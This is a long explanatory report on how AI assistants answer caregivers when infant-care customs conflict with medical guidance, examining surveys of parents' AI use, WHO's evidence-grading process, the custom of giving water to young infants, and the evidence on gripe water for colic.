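# How AI Assistants Should Answer When Infant-Care Customs and Medical Guidance Conflict

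## Who advises parents, and why their advice differs

Families learn infant care mostly from one another. Grandmothers, aunts and neighbours hand down customs, which are practices that a family follows because its community does, whatever their origin. Examples include giving a newborn a spoonful of water, putting honey on a baby's lips, and having mother and baby share a bed. Health authorities publish advice on the same practices. These authorities include national health services, associations of doctors and the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations. They all reject some customs but contradict one another on others. Since late 2022, many caregivers (parents, grandparents and anyone else who looks after a child) have also consulted chatbots, called AI assistants in this report. The assistants draw on all of this material and must use it to answer a particular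 person about a particular baby.

Suppose it is 31°C in England and a mother asks an AI assistant whether her formula-fed two-month-old needs water. Her own mother has already told her to give sips all day, as she did with her own children. The NHS's *Keeping your baby safe in the sun*, last reviewed in September 2024, says that a bottle-fed baby can have a little cooled boiled water on top of the usual milk, while a fully breastfed baby needs none before starting solid food. WHO and UNICEF recommend breast milk and nothing else, not even water, for the first six months.

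WHO was describing exclusive breastfeeding there, not giving a rule for formula, but a tired parent may well miss the distinction. Advice also differs within one country. Health for Under 5s' *Drinks for your baby*, another British source, advises against extra water before six months for both breastfed and bottle-fed babies, and tells parents to speak to a health visitor (a community nurse for families with young children) or a family doctor before giving any. In Australia, Pregnancy, Birth and Baby's *When can babies drink water* suggests water in hot weather for babies older than six months.

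### How many parents ask an assistant, and why

The best recent count of parents using AI comes from *AI and Parenting*, an American survey of 1,004 parents conducted in April 2026 by Lurie Children's, a Chicago hospital. Of these parents, 81% had used AI for some parenting task, and among those users 43% did so weekly and 15% daily. Health or medical information was the most common use, at 53%, ahead of meal planning. These figures don't measure AI use for infant care specifically, because the parents had children of any age up to 17 and many wanted help with homework.

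Half of the parents said they always double-check AI's parenting advice, 41% said they sometimes do, and 9% said they never do. Still, 31% had at some point followed it over their own instincts, and three in ten of those, or about one parent in eleven overall, had done so on a health matter. Parents asked AI about health more than any other subject, though discipline was the only subject on which they were more hesitant to rely on it.

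Interviews are more useful than surveys for learning why parents ask infant-care questions. *Experiences of Primiparous Mothers Using ChatGPT for Breastfeeding and Infant Care* (Savaş, Tümkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 first-time mothers in Istanbul whose babies were two to six months old. Only mothers who had already used ChatGPT were eligible, so the study cannot show how common the habit is. The mothers liked being able to ask questions at night, by voice message, while breastfeeding, and they did not want to bother doctors with small things. Some sent ChatGPT daily photographs of the umbilical cord stump or the baby's stool. One said that ChatGPT, unlike the people around her, did not look at her strangely when she asked questions. Another had plenty of relatives at hand, but the youngest of their children was thirty, and she trusted ChatGPT more because it seemed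 up to date.

Some of these mothers turn to an assistant because they doubt the family's customs, and they expect it to know the current rule. They also limit how much they rely on it. One mother said she would call the doctor about a fever because ChatGPT tends to give everyone similar answers.

There is less evidence from Australia. In *Exploring Women's Perspectives on Receiving AI-Enabled Digital Support for Infant Feeding*, Stanley, Jackson and colleagues surveyed 164 mothers between August 2023 and July 2024 about a service that did not yet exist. About 53% were open to AI telling them when to see a professional about breastfeeding, and 41% to AI advice on breastfeeding problems. The researchers counted "somewhat open" as not open, so a looser definition would give higher figures. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander mothers were less open to being referred by AI, with about 0.3 times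 the odds of other mothers. CHILDmags' *Would you let AI help raise your kids* reported in 2026 that the Parenting Research Centre had asked Australian parents about their actual use of AI but had not yet analysed their answers. Some baby-tracking apps are adding chatbots, so a parent can consult one without having looked for it.

### Who issues guidance, and for whom

WHO writes mainly for governments. Its 2023 guideline on complementary feeding (foods in addition to breast milk or formula) names policymakers and programme staff as the intended readers and adds that caregivers may also use it. The stated objective is to help member states and other organisations make their own informed recommendations. When an assistant quotes WHO to a parent, the parent gets guidance that WHO expected a ministry to adapt first.

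National authorities, meaning health ministries, public health services and medicines regulators, adapt WHO's guidance for their own countries. They know the local water supply, diseases and clinics, and they can write to parents directly. The NHS page, for example, addresses the reader as "you" and refers her to a health visitor for advice about her own baby. WHO published a handbook on adapting its guidance in 2023. *Spotlight*, a July 2026 post on the health-information forum HIFA, welcomed the handbook but described clear challenges for national policymakers in fitting global guidance to local evidence.

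Professional societies are associations of clinicians, such as the American Academy of Pediatrics or the European Society for Paediatric Gastroenterology, Hepatology and Nutrition (ESPGHAN). Their members see children one at a time, and these two societies work largely in countries with safe water and plentiful food. Medicines regulators decide which products companies may sell as medicines and what the labels may claim. Their orders go to manufacturers and importers, and parents usually learn of them through a label, a recall or a product's absence from shops.

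### Advice for a population and advice for one child

Grandmothers and health ministries can both be right about what they have seen and still give different advice, partly because a ministry sees far more infants. Suppose a practice seriously harms one infant in 1,000. A woman who has raised five children and watched her sisters raise theirs has probably never seen that harm. In a country with 600,000 births a year, if every family follows the practice, the ministry will count about 600 injured infants annually.

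A rule that is right on average can also fit a particular child badly. WHO's complementary-feeding guideline covers children born at full term. It leaves out preterm and low-birth-weight infants, children with acute malnutrition or serious illness, disabled children, and children living in emergencies. Even when the guideline covers a child, WHO asks health workers to manage that child individually.

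Advice on vitamin D for breastfed infants can depend on whether the baby was born early. For those born at term, WHO (2022) recommends supplements only as part of rigorous research. For preterm or low-birth-weight infants who are fed human milk and have no other source of vitamin D, WHO (2022) says health workers may consider supplements if they explain the benefits and risks and decide together with the parents. An assistant that does not know whether the baby was born early cannot tell which recommendation applies.

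### How a panel gets from evidence to a recommendation

The 2023 guideline is a good example because WHO described the procedure in detail. WHO sought panel members from universities, health ministries and non-governmental organisations and checked them for conflicts of interest. The panel met once in 2019 and six times online between 2020 and 2023. It first framed questions that compare two practices, such as breastfeeding in the second year and stopping at twelve months. WHO then commissioned ten systematic reviews, in which researchers search for all the relevant studies on a question and, where possible, pool the results.

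The next step is to rate the evidence using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), the method that WHO uses. The certainty of evidence is how confident a panel is that the estimated effects are true, and it is rated high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low, according to WHO's account of its methods. Raters then mark the evidence down for flawed study design, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, unpublished studies, or a poor match between the people studied and the people the advice is for. They can mark observational studies up, for example when the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

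The evidence for much of infant care starts near the bottom of this scale because no ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign newborns to a practice they suspect of causing serious harm. Outside supplements and fortified foods, WHO's panel rated almost all of its evidence low or very low.

The panel decides what to advise, and how firmly, only after this step. The firmness, called the strength of the recommendation, is a separate rating. "Strong" means the panel is confident that the good effects outweigh the bad, and "conditional" means it is less sure. For a conditional recommendation, WHO's *Introduction to guidelines* says that most people in the situation would want the recommended course but many would not, so it calls for a shared decision. WHO's panel also used a third label, "context-specific", for things that do more good than harm but that not every population needs.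 A recommendation passed if 70% of members voted for its direction or strength, though in practice the panel reached consensus on everything except supplements and fortified foods.

The strength of a recommendation doesn't always match the certainty of its evidence. WHO strongly recommends breastfeeding for two years or beyond, though the evidence is of very low certainty. The review of 146 studies found that children still breastfeeding in their second year had fewer gut and respiratory infections, no difference in IQ, and about twice the odds of wasting (being dangerously thin). The reviewers suspected that mothers nursed longer because a child was growing poorly, rather than that longer nursing caused the wasting. Several panel members were uneasy about the quality of the evidence. The panel based its decision mainly on other knowledge: breast milk supplies about 44% of a breastfed child's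 energy in the second year, it contains antibodies, sick children will take it when they refuse food, and it probably costs less than other milk. By contrast, small sachets of nutrient-rich paste had high-certainty evidence but received only a context-specific recommendation, for populations short of food.

GRADE's developers reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, except in special circumstances (Guyatt et al., 2025, *Core GRADE 7*). GRADE recognises five such situations. In each, according to MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. WHO has often been less strict. An older count, *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence*, found that 160 of 289 strong recommendations rested on low or very low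 confidence.

*A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2015) reports the reasons panel members gave. Some were sure of the benefits regardless of the evidence's formal rating, and the researchers thought this certainty was only sometimes warranted. Others mentioned politics or feared that governments would ignore conditional recommendations. A strong WHO recommendation therefore doesn't reliably indicate strong evidence. It may reflect good indirect knowledge or a worry about being ignored, and a reader has to read the panel's reasoning to find out which.

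### What else goes into the decision

Besides evidence about health, panels weigh what people value, what an action costs, whether health services can deliver it (feasibility), whether families and health workers will go along with it (acceptability), and whether it narrows or widens the gap between rich and poor (equity). Guyatt et al. treat cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity as secondary for an individual patient but most important for a population.

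These inputs seem to have mattered in the advice on cow's milk. In two randomised trials, infants of 6 to 11 months who drank cow's milk had about four times the anaemia risk of those on formula, though the estimate was very uncertain (1.7 to 9.7 times). WHO's panel still advised that non-breastfed infants of this age can have either. It found no difference in growth, noted that children can get iron from meat or supplements, and considered the high price of formula a reason to favour animal milk. The NHS, writing for a richer country, tells parents to keep breast milk or infant formula as the main drink throughout the first year. Both recommendations are defensible for the families they were written for.

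The evidence on these other inputs is often poorer than the medical evidence. WHO's panel found almost no evidence on equity and no studies of how caregivers value different milks, and it often relied on its members' own experience. A panel with different members could have reached different judgments.

### Four kinds of conflict

The simplest conflict is between a custom and authorities who agree with each other. If the two-month-old in the heatwave is fully breastfed, her grandmother disagrees with WHO and both British sources. Giving honey to a newborn is another example. Agreement among bodies that differ in wealth, methods and readership is some reason to trust their advice, even where each has only modest evidence, so an assistant can give a plain answer.

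Medical authorities disagree about formula-fed babies. They disagree more widely about vitamin D. WHO advised against routine use in breastfed term infants but acknowledged that many countries recommend it from the first weeks of life. They also disagree about when to introduce solid food, which WHO recommends starting at six months and ESPGHAN accepts from four. Several professional societies responded to WHO's 2023 guideline with a joint paper, *World Health Organization (WHO) guideline on the complementary feeding of infants*, which shared WHO's aims but warned that parts of its advice might do unintended harm. Such disputes can end. The American Academy of Pediatrics used to call for 12 months of breastfeeding and now supports two years or beyond if mother and child wish. While a dispute continues, "doctors advise" is misleading because a caregiver can find doctors who advise something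 else.

Some apparent contradictions come from applying one rule in different settings. In guidance on HIV and infant feeding, WHO recommends formula where the home has safe water and sanitation, the family can get enough formula, and someone can prepare it cleanly and often. WHO may therefore give opposite but sound advice to a mother with HIV who has a reliable tap and one who carries water from a river. In such cases, it helps to ask about the home before answering.

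Products cause the remaining kind of conflict. A regulator in one country may let any shop sell a remedy that a regulator elsewhere keeps out, as has happened with gripe water, a liquid that families give for colic. Legal sale does not imply that anyone has approved the contents, though parents understandably assume it does. Companies market follow-up formula heavily for older babies and toddlers, and many families buy it, although WHO and many paediatric societies consider it unnecessary. When relatives have brought a remedy from abroad, an assistant needs to know where the family bought it and what the label lists, because remedies with the same name can have different recipes in different countries.

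## Water before six months

Surveys measure this custom indirectly. An interviewer asks a mother what her baby had in the past day and night, and the baby counts as exclusively breastfed if it had only breast milk, apart from medicines, vitamins and oral rehydration salts. In *Measuring breastfeeding prevalence using demographic and health surveys*, Chabé-Ferret (2024) reanalyzed the answers from 225 surveys in 74 low- and middle-income countries. In the average survey, 34% of babies under six months had only breast milk, and about 19% had breast milk and plain water but nothing else. The second share was below 10% in the Americas, between 10% and 25% in Asia, and above 30% in parts of Africa. It has been falling slowly, and all the surveys predate March 2020, so today's shares are probably somewhat lower.

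The calculation leaves out babies who get water alongside formula or food. A 2012 national survey in Mexico found that 51% of infants under six months got water (*Infant Feeding Practices That Substitute Exclusive Breastfeeding in a Semi-Rural Mexican Community*). In West and Central Africa, about 40% of infants got water as well as breast milk in 2017 (Michaud-Létourneau, Gayard and colleagues, 2023, *"Stronger with Breastmilk Only" Initiative in 5 African Countries*). In Nigeria, more than 90% of mothers breastfeed, but the exclusive breastfeeding rate has stalled at 29%, according to the 2023–24 national survey (Obinna, 2026, *Nigeria: Only 3 in 10 Nigerian Babies Receive Exclusive Breastmilk*). UNICEF's *Too few children benefit from recommended breastfeeding practices* puts the exclusive rate at 48% worldwide and 60% in South Asia.

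Even these rates overstate exclusive breastfeeding, because a baby who had water last week but not yesterday counts as exclusively breastfed. Talbert, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Exclusive breastfeeding in first-time mothers in rural Kenya*, avoided this problem by visiting 20 mothers nine times between late pregnancy and six months after birth. In the third month, 14 of the 20 were giving only breast milk, but only two did so from birth to six months.

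### Why families give water

The Kenyan mothers gave water because the baby seemed thirsty, because "the sun is fierce", or because they thought their own milk was hot. Some offered a drink when the baby watched adults drinking, and one started after her baby lapped at the bath water. One father brought coconut water on the first day, on his mother's instruction, because the baby had not yet sucked. Another baby was given sugar solution on the first day because the mother feared she had too little milk.

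*A systematic review of hot weather impacts on infant feeding practices* (Edney, Kovats and colleagues, 2022) describes families in a Pakistani slum who asked an important relative to give a baby's first feed, in order to pass on moral values. Many of these mothers also threw away colostrum, the thick first milk, because they thought it was stale. In many places, relatives give babies sips of water for hiccups, stomach trouble or fever. Some Mexican women understood "exclusive breastfeeding" to include water and tea, so a mother can sincerely tell an assistant that her baby is exclusively breastfed when the baby also drinks water.

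Heat is a common reason for giving young infants water, but not a universal one. In Lesotho, where it is rarely very hot, mothers regularly gave water and none cited the weather. They often said nurses had advised it.

Health workers did much to spread the custom. Maternity hospitals in many countries once routinely gave newborns water or glucose water. The Rehydration Project, a website about diarrhoea and its treatment, cites a study in a Ghanaian city where 93% of midwives thought all infants should have water from the first day. It also reports that many nurses in Egypt told mothers to give sugar water after delivery. A grandmother who says the hospital told her to give water may well be remembering correctly, and an assistant can acknowledge that before explaining that the advice has changed.

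### Whether breastfed babies need water in the heat

Breast milk is about 88% water. It is also low in the salts and other dissolved substances that the kidneys have to flush out, so a breastfed baby needs less water for its size than an older child on a saltier diet. MCHIP, a maternal and child health programme, makes this point in its guidance on hot, dry climates. A thirsty baby can get more water by feeding more often.

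In a 1991 study in *The Lancet*, Sachdev and colleagues tested whether that is enough. They compared 45 healthy boys aged one to four months in a tropical climate, some fed only breast milk and others also given water. According to Edney and colleagues, the two groups did not differ significantly in urine output, urine or blood concentration, weight change or rectal temperature. The babies fed only breast milk drank more milk and also took in more fluid altogether, so the water given to the other babies had apparently displaced more than its own volume of milk.

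Ashraf and colleagues asked the mothers of 26 Pakistani infants, aged two to four months, to stop giving water for about a week and then start again. The babies gained weight in both weeks, and their blood sodium and urine concentration barely changed. When the researchers then gave the babies desmopressin, a drug that makes the kidneys hold on to water, their urine became more concentrated. This suggests that the babies had not been dehydrated, because their kidneys could have saved more water if they had run short.

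Two studies covered babies who might be expected to cope less well without extra water. In Honduras, Cohen and colleagues tested the urine of 127 boys born at term with low birth weight, and it stayed dilute on breast milk alone. In India, Kusuma and colleagues followed 205 babies born slightly early through their first week, including in summer. Those on breast milk alone were no more likely to lose too much weight or develop high blood sodium, a sign of dehydration, than those who also had other feeds.

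Edney and colleagues found nine such studies, conducted in air temperatures from 11°C to 41°C, and every one concluded that breastfed babies did not need extra water. But the reviewers rated only Sachdev's and Kusuma's studies as good, most of the others had no comparison group, and none measured whether the mothers were dehydrated. The evidence is weakest for dry heat, where it comes from one study of 44 infants in India and one of 15 Bedouin infants in the Sinai desert, both rated poor. The average urine reading in the Indian study was unremarkable, but the highest was 1.036, and two other teams treated about 1.02 as the limit of normal. No agreed cut-off exists, so one high reading proves little. The general advice is sound, but the reading is still a reason to watch the individual baby in extreme heat and to make sure the mother drinks enough.

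### Three separate harms

WHO's *Why can't we give water to a breastfeeding baby* (2020) gives two main objections to water before six months. The water may be dirty and cause infection, and it may displace milk. A baby who fills up on water feeds less, which makes the mother produce less milk, so families who give water because they doubt the supply can cause the shortage they feared.

Too much water can also lower the sodium in a baby's blood, a condition called hyponatraemia. *What are the recommendations for giving water during infancy? (2022)*, a briefing from an English hospital trust, explains that babies' kidneys are still maturing and cannot fully regulate the balance of water and salts. When blood sodium falls, water moves into brain cells and makes them swell. The baby may vomit, become drowsy or puffy in the face, or have seizures.

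These last two harms depend on the amount. Suppose a four-month-old weighs 6 kg and usually drinks 900 ml of milk a day. The Rehydration Project puts daily fluid needs at this age at 140 to 160 ml per kilogram, or 840 to 960 ml for her. On a hot day, her grandmother gives her three 100 ml bottles of water. If she drinks 300 ml less milk as a result, she gets no extra fluid and loses a third of the day's energy and protein. If she still drinks all her milk, she takes in 1,200 ml, or 200 ml per kilogram, and her kidneys have to remove the excess.

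If they fell behind and she retained all 300 ml, her sodium would fall from a normal 140 millimoles per litre to about 129. Doctors generally treat anything below 135 as low. This calculation assumes that her body holds 3.6 litres of water (60% of her weight), so the same sodium would be spread through 3.9 litres (140 × 3.6 ÷ 3.9). It is a worst case, because a healthy baby would pass much of the water as urine. On the same assumptions, a 5 ml spoonful would lower her sodium by only 0.2.

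*Infantile Status Epilepticus*, a 2024 case report, describes a five-month-old girl who had prolonged seizures after getting too much water between frequent formula feeds. *A Case of Hyponatremia-induced Seizures in an Infant Secondary to Water Intoxication* (Houck, Ganti and Vera, 2019) reports that low sodium is the leading cause of new seizures without fever in babies under six months whose examination is otherwise normal, and that the low sodium usually results from a feeding error. The infant in that case had been drinking almond milk.

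That describes babies who have seizures. It doesn't measure the risk for babies who drink water, which nobody has estimated well. The risk from a few sips must be small, since millions of infants get them. Where water is unsafe, infection and drinking less milk are much more likely to hurt a baby than low sodium is. Where tap water is clean, low sodium matters more by comparison, and a parent who hears only about germs may reasonably conclude that boiled water is fine in any amount.

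### What the authorities advise

The table compares the British advice from the heatwave example with advice from other authorities. The American Academy of Pediatrics' advice comes from Rethy's *Choose Water for Healthy Hydration*, a page for parents last updated in July 2024. The West African ministry's advice comes from Burkina Faso, where the health minister tells people in the voice-over of a newborn-care video not to give newborns water, and explains why.

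| Source | Breastfed, under six months | Formula-fed, under six months, in hot weather |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | No water, even in heat | Its answer covers breastfed babies only |
| NHS | No water before solid food | A little cooled boiled water on top of usual milk |
| Health for Under 5s (UK) | No water | No water; expect more frequent feeds |
| American Academy of Pediatrics (Rethy) | No water | No water |
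| Pregnancy, Birth and Baby (Australia) | No water, even in heat | No water, even in heat |
| Burkina Faso's health ministry (Michaud-Létourneau and colleagues) | No water | Its campaign promotes breast milk only |

Of these, only the NHS permits water for a formula-fed baby. It also suggests trying cooled boiled water if a bottle-fed baby wakes at night after having all the usual milk. It gives no reason for treating formula-fed babies differently and no maximum amount of water. The hot-climate studies cannot show whether this difference is justified, because all the infants in them were breastfed.

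The missing amount matters because a parent who reads "a little" has to guess how much is too much. The girl in the 2024 case report had been drinking water between formula feeds, which the NHS allows, but she drank too much of it. Local NHS services add some limits. Just One Norfolk's *Formula Feeding Your Baby In Hot Weather* allows small amounts between feeds, but never in place of a feed, and warns parents not to water down the formula.

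The two positions are closer in practice than the table suggests. Under both, water should not replace milk, and a parent can offer an extra milk feed first. An assistant answering the English mother from the heatwave example can suggest the extra feed, tell her that the NHS also permits a little cooled boiled water, and mention that other services advise against giving water.

### A campaign against water

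Stronger With Breastmilk Only is the largest attempt to change this custom. UNICEF, WHO and the nutrition programme Alive & Thrive launched it in November 2019 for the 24 countries of West and Central Africa. They chose to start with water as a way to change other feeding habits too, according to The CI Global's *Stronger with Breastmilk Only*. Of the young parents UNICEF had polled in ten of the countries, 55% believed that babies need water in the first six months, ReliefWeb reported.

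Grandmothers, nurses and ministers all influence what a baby drinks, so the organisers did not expect leaflets for mothers to be enough. They lobbied governments, trained health workers and used mass media, and left each country to adapt the materials. In Chad, two mobile phone companies sent free messages to nearly five million subscribers. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the president's wife launched the campaign and appeared in broadcasts. Other countries recruited religious and traditional leaders.

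Michaud-Létourneau and colleagues evaluated the lobbying in Burkina Faso, Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and Sierra Leone, using about 300 documents and 43 interviews from 2021 and 2022. They concluded that it had made policy more supportive of breastfeeding. Sierra Leone, for example, passed a law on breast-milk substitutes in 2021, building on years of earlier work. They traced each step in Burkina Faso, from meetings and workshops to funding, coordination and new training materials, and checked whether something else could explain the change.

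The researchers did not measure whether fewer babies got water. Most of the people they interviewed came from the organisations and ministries running the campaign, as they acknowledged. UNICEF and Alive & Thrive paid for the study, and several of the researchers worked for one or the other. The study provides decent evidence that governments took part, but very little evidence of what families did.

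Exclusive breastfeeding in Burkina Faso rose from 38.2% in 2012 to 64.3% in 2020, according to health ministry surveys cited in *Countries' experiences scaling up national breastfeeding, protection, promotion and support programmes*. The government launched its breastfeeding campaign only in June 2020 (Alive & Thrive, *Burkina Faso launches campaign to promote exclusive breastfeeding*), so nearly all of the rise must have other causes. Support groups for mothers may be one of them, and trials of counselling elsewhere, which a later section covers, make that plausible.

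Burkina Faso has since added questions about the campaign's messages to its national nutrition survey, which would allow researchers to compare mothers who heard them with mothers who did not. Even then, mothers who heard the messages might say they gave no water because they had learned that interviewers hope to hear that answer.

### What to find out before answering

In many cases, the baby's age is enough to decide the answer. From about six months, once a baby has started solid food, sips of water with meals are fine, and Rethy suggests 4 to 8 ounces (roughly 120 to 240 ml) a day until the first birthday. But a 3 kg baby in the first week needs only 240 to 300 ml of fluid a day, according to the Rehydration Project, so a single 60 ml drink of water would take up a fifth to a quarter of that.

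If a baby is formula-fed, the assistant should ask how the family mixes the feeds. Diluted formula can lower a baby's sodium just as bottles of water can. Some parents add water because they are running out of powder, which the Cleveland Clinic mentions in its advice. These parents need help getting formula more than a warning about water.

If a baby has already had water, how worried to be depends on the amount. If a well baby had one spoonful at a naming ceremony yesterday, the family can carry on with milk and watch for diarrhoea. If the baby has been getting several bottles of water a day, the family should stop giving it, offer milk as often as the baby wants it, and speak to a health worker that day.

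If a family is going to give water anyway, the source matters. The English briefing recommends boiled and cooled tap water for babies under six months. It advises against bottled water, but says families with no alternative should choose a brand with less than 200 mg of sodium and no more than 250 mg of sulphate per litre. Boiling kills germs, but the water can still displace milk and lower the baby's blood sodium.

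Signs of illness override everything else. Rethy's signs of dehydration are fewer wet nappies than usual, unusual sleepiness, a sunken soft spot on the head and crying without tears. Six to eight wet nappies a day is typical according to that American page, and four to six according to the English briefing, so a drop from the baby's own pattern is probably more informative than either count. Sleepiness is harder to interpret because too much water can also make a baby drowsy. A parent cannot tell the two causes apart at home, and more water would make overhydration worse, so an unusually drowsy baby needs medical care straight away.

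## Gripe water

Gripe water began as a commercial product that William Woodward, a pharmacist in Nottingham, England, started selling in 1851. His mixture contained dill oil, sodium bicarbonate (baking soda), sugar, water and 3.6% alcohol. He took the idea from doctors who treated babies for "fen fever", a form of malaria, with a similar liquid that also seemed to calm them.

Gripe water was mild by the standards of the day. Wellcome Collection, a London museum of health, describes another popular baby medicine, Soothing Syrup, that originally contained morphine and alcohol. Several Californian children died or fell into comas after overdoses. By 1912 Woodward's firm was advertising as far away as New Zealand. One newspaper advertisement in the Papers Past archive included a letter from a London pharmacy vouching that gripe water contained no opiate.

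The firm also sold it as a family tradition, with the slogan "Granny told Mother and Mother told me". *Is gripe water baby-friendly?* (Adhisivam, 2012) quotes a nearly identical slogan from India, where by then it was often true. Some people no longer think of the product as English. Talbert and colleagues, who report that mothers in rural Kenya gave it for crying in the first two months, describe it as a mixture from Ayurveda, India's traditional medicine.

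Surveys in India, England and South Africa have found heavy use of gripe water. *Gripe Water Administration in Infants 1-6 months of Age* (Jain, Gunasekaran and colleagues, 2015) found that 64% of 335 mothers at a well-baby clinic in Puducherry, in southern India, gave it. Adhisivam cites a 1990 survey in Sheffield, England, in which 64% of 200 mothers had given it within the first month. *Perceived effectiveness of complementary medicine by mothers of infants with colic* (Di Gaspero, Razlog and colleagues, 2019) reports that 41% of 152 mothers in South Africa had used it. All of these mothers had tried complementary medicine for colic, so the share among all South African mothers is probably lower.

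### One name, many recipes

The British manufacturer removed the alcohol and sugar in 1992, according to Australian Pharmacist's *Gripe Water*. Bottles with the same brand name still differ between countries. The table compares the British product, as described in Reckitt Benckiser's *Woodwards Gripe Water* (2025), with the Indian one, as described in Wisdom Library's *Woodward's Celebrated Gripe Water*. The Indian details come from an online shop, so a bottle on sale today may not match them.

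| | Woodward's in the UK | Woodward's in India |
|---|---|---|
| Alkali in 5 ml | 52.5 mg sodium bicarbonate | 50 mg sarjikakshara, an alkaline salt |
| Dill oil in 5 ml | 2.3 mg | 0.005 ml |
| Sweetener in 5 ml | 950 mg maltitol | 1,100 mg sugar |
| Youngest age | One month | Newborn |
| Most per day at 1–6 months | 30 ml | 15 ml |
| Stated purpose | Distress from wind | Stomach pain, teething, digestion and "healthy growth" |

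Other brands have less in common. Adhisivam listed eight sold in India, including one with 13 plant ingredients and another that gave its contents only as "herbal medicine". Most of these contained no alcohol. Some gripe waters, though, have contained as much as 9%, and adults have become addicted to them. A gripe water in a recent Iranian trial contained cumin and dill, and products elsewhere may contain fennel, ginger, chamomile or charcoal.

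### Colic, and why remedies seem to work

Colic is excessive crying in an otherwise healthy baby. By the traditional definition, the baby cries for more than three hours a day, on more than three days a week, for at least three weeks. The crying often comes in the late afternoon or evening, and the baby may pull up its knees. Researchers have proposed trapped gas, milk allergy, an immature gut and several other causes, but nobody has established one.

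Colic nearly always goes away. *Mothers' Perceptions and Attitudes About Infantile Colic in Jazan, Saudi Arabia* (Mustafa, Kariri et al., 2023) cites a 2017 review in which colic affected 17% to 25% of babies in the first six weeks, 11% at eight to nine weeks and 0.6% at ten to twelve weeks. At these rates, if 200 of 1,000 babies have colic in the first six weeks, about six will still have it at ten to twelve weeks. If all 200 families had bought gripe water, about 194 of them would have seen their baby get better after taking it, even if the gripe water did nothing.

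The same thing happens over shorter periods. Parents tend to reach for a remedy on the worst evening, and the next evening is likely to be better whatever they do. Individual bouts also end on their own. The South African mothers most often said a bout lasted 11 to 20 minutes, so a spoonful given after ten minutes will often seem to work quickly.

Trials show how large this effect can be. Simethicone, a drug for trapped wind, did no better than a placebo in two colic studies. Yet *Expert Opinion on the Efficacy and Safety of Antispasmodics* describes a trial in which 68% of the babies taking it were crying half as much or less after 28 days. *Effectiveness of Mentha piperita in the Treatment of Infantile Colic* compared peppermint with simethicone, and every parent reported an improvement.

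Gripe water may also have a small real effect, because sweet liquids can soothe babies. That would explain a few calmer minutes, but it would not mean that the dill or bicarbonate had treated anything.

### Whether gripe water works

Two randomised trials, both in Iran, have used gripe water itself, but neither included a placebo. Attarha, Rosbahani and Youssefi (2008), in *Comparison of the effect of fennel essence and gripe water syrup*, gave 81 babies either fennel essence or gripe water for a week. Crying fell in both groups, and the groups did not differ significantly at the end. But 63% of the gripe water group cried for less than an hour a day at the start, so most did not have colic by the traditional definition.

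The other trial, with a target of 64 babies, compared gripe water with a herbal syrup whose manufacturer paid for the whole trial, according to IRCT's *Studying the effect of Herbal Drug Entitled Baby Colic* (2025), an entry in Iran's trial registry. The researchers registered the trial about seven months after recruitment was due to end, and they do not plan to share the babies' individual data because the company objects. The entry contains no results.

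Some other herbs have better evidence. *The effect of fennel (Foeniculum Vulgare) seed oil emulsion in infantile colic* (2003) compared fennel seed oil with a placebo in 125 babies, and colic cleared up in 65% of the fennel group and 24% of the placebo group. In *Efficacy of herbal tea preparation in infantile colic* (1993), colic disappeared in 19 of 33 babies given a tea that included fennel, chamomile and liquorice, and in 9 of 35 given a placebo. *A randomized double-blind placebo-controlled trial of a standardized extract of Matricariae recutita* (2005) tested a combination of chamomile, fennel and lemon balm on 93 breastfed babies. Crying fell in 85% of the treated babies and 49% of those given a placebo.

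Shojaei, Heidary and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Fennel on Infantile Colic*, pooled these three trials and found that the herbs reduced crying by about 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. The trials were small and lasted a week. The review is also careless in places. It reports no variation between the trials' results but then concludes that the variation was high.

These findings don't show that gripe water works better than a placebo, even if fennel does and gripe water did as well as fennel. A small trial can easily miss a real difference between two treatments, and most of the babies in the 2008 trial cried too little to show one. The herbal trials also don't apply to the British product, which contains dill and none of the herbs tested.

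The successful tea could displace a lot of milk. Mustafa and colleagues give the dose as 150 ml three times a day. That adds up to 450 ml, half of what the four-month-old in the water example drinks in a day.

The conventional alternatives are not much better supported. PrescQIPP's *Management of infantile colic* (2022), a bulletin for the NHS, tells prescribers to stop giving simethicone, gripe water and lactase drops (an enzyme that breaks down milk sugar) for colic because the evidence is too weak. It also advises against herbal supplements and probiotics. The evidence on probiotics is mixed. *Current Therapeutic Approaches in Infantile Colic* (2025) links one strain of *Lactobacillus reuteri* to less crying in breastfed babies. But *Diagnosis and Treatment Approaches in Infantile Colic (IC)* reports that the largest trial of that strain in babies with colic found no benefit.

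### Whether it does harm

Gripe water has not been shown to work, but the evidence that it is itself harmful to babies is weak. Most of that evidence comes from Jain and colleagues' survey in Puducherry, which compared 215 babies who had gripe water with 120 who did not.

| Problem | Gripe water | No gripe water | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colic | 29 of 215 | 1 of 120 | 18.6 (2.5 to 138) |
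| Constipation | 42 of 215 | 7 of 120 | 3.9 (1.7 to 9.0) |
| Vomiting | 12 of 215 | 3 of 120 | 2.3 (0.6 to 8.3) |

Jain and colleagues call all three differences significant, but the confidence interval for vomiting includes 1, which would mean no difference. The link with constipation is statistically stronger. Still, the researchers questioned each mother only once, so they could not tell whether the gripe water or the problem came first. The odds of colic were 18 times as high among babies given gripe water, but this is much more likely to be because mothers give it to babies who cry than because a spoonful of dill water causes colic. Mothers may also give it to constipated babies, since 82% of the users said it helped digestion.

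The babies who had no gripe water were also all exclusively breastfed, so other differences in feeding could explain part of the gap. Spitting up milk was less common among babies given gripe water (2 babies) than among those who had none (5 babies). PrescQIPP's bulletin misreports the 2 as 29, so an assistant that relies on it would report a harm that the survey did not find.

Contaminated gripe water has made babies ill. Adhisivam describes a nine-month-old who went into septic shock from *Pseudomonas* bacteria after drinking gripe water. In 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigated the illness of a six-week-old in Minnesota and found *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, in the apple flavour of Baby's Bliss Gripe Water. The agency told consumers to throw the bottles away. These cases are good reasons to care who made a bottle and how, but they don't show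 that uncontaminated gripe water is dangerous.

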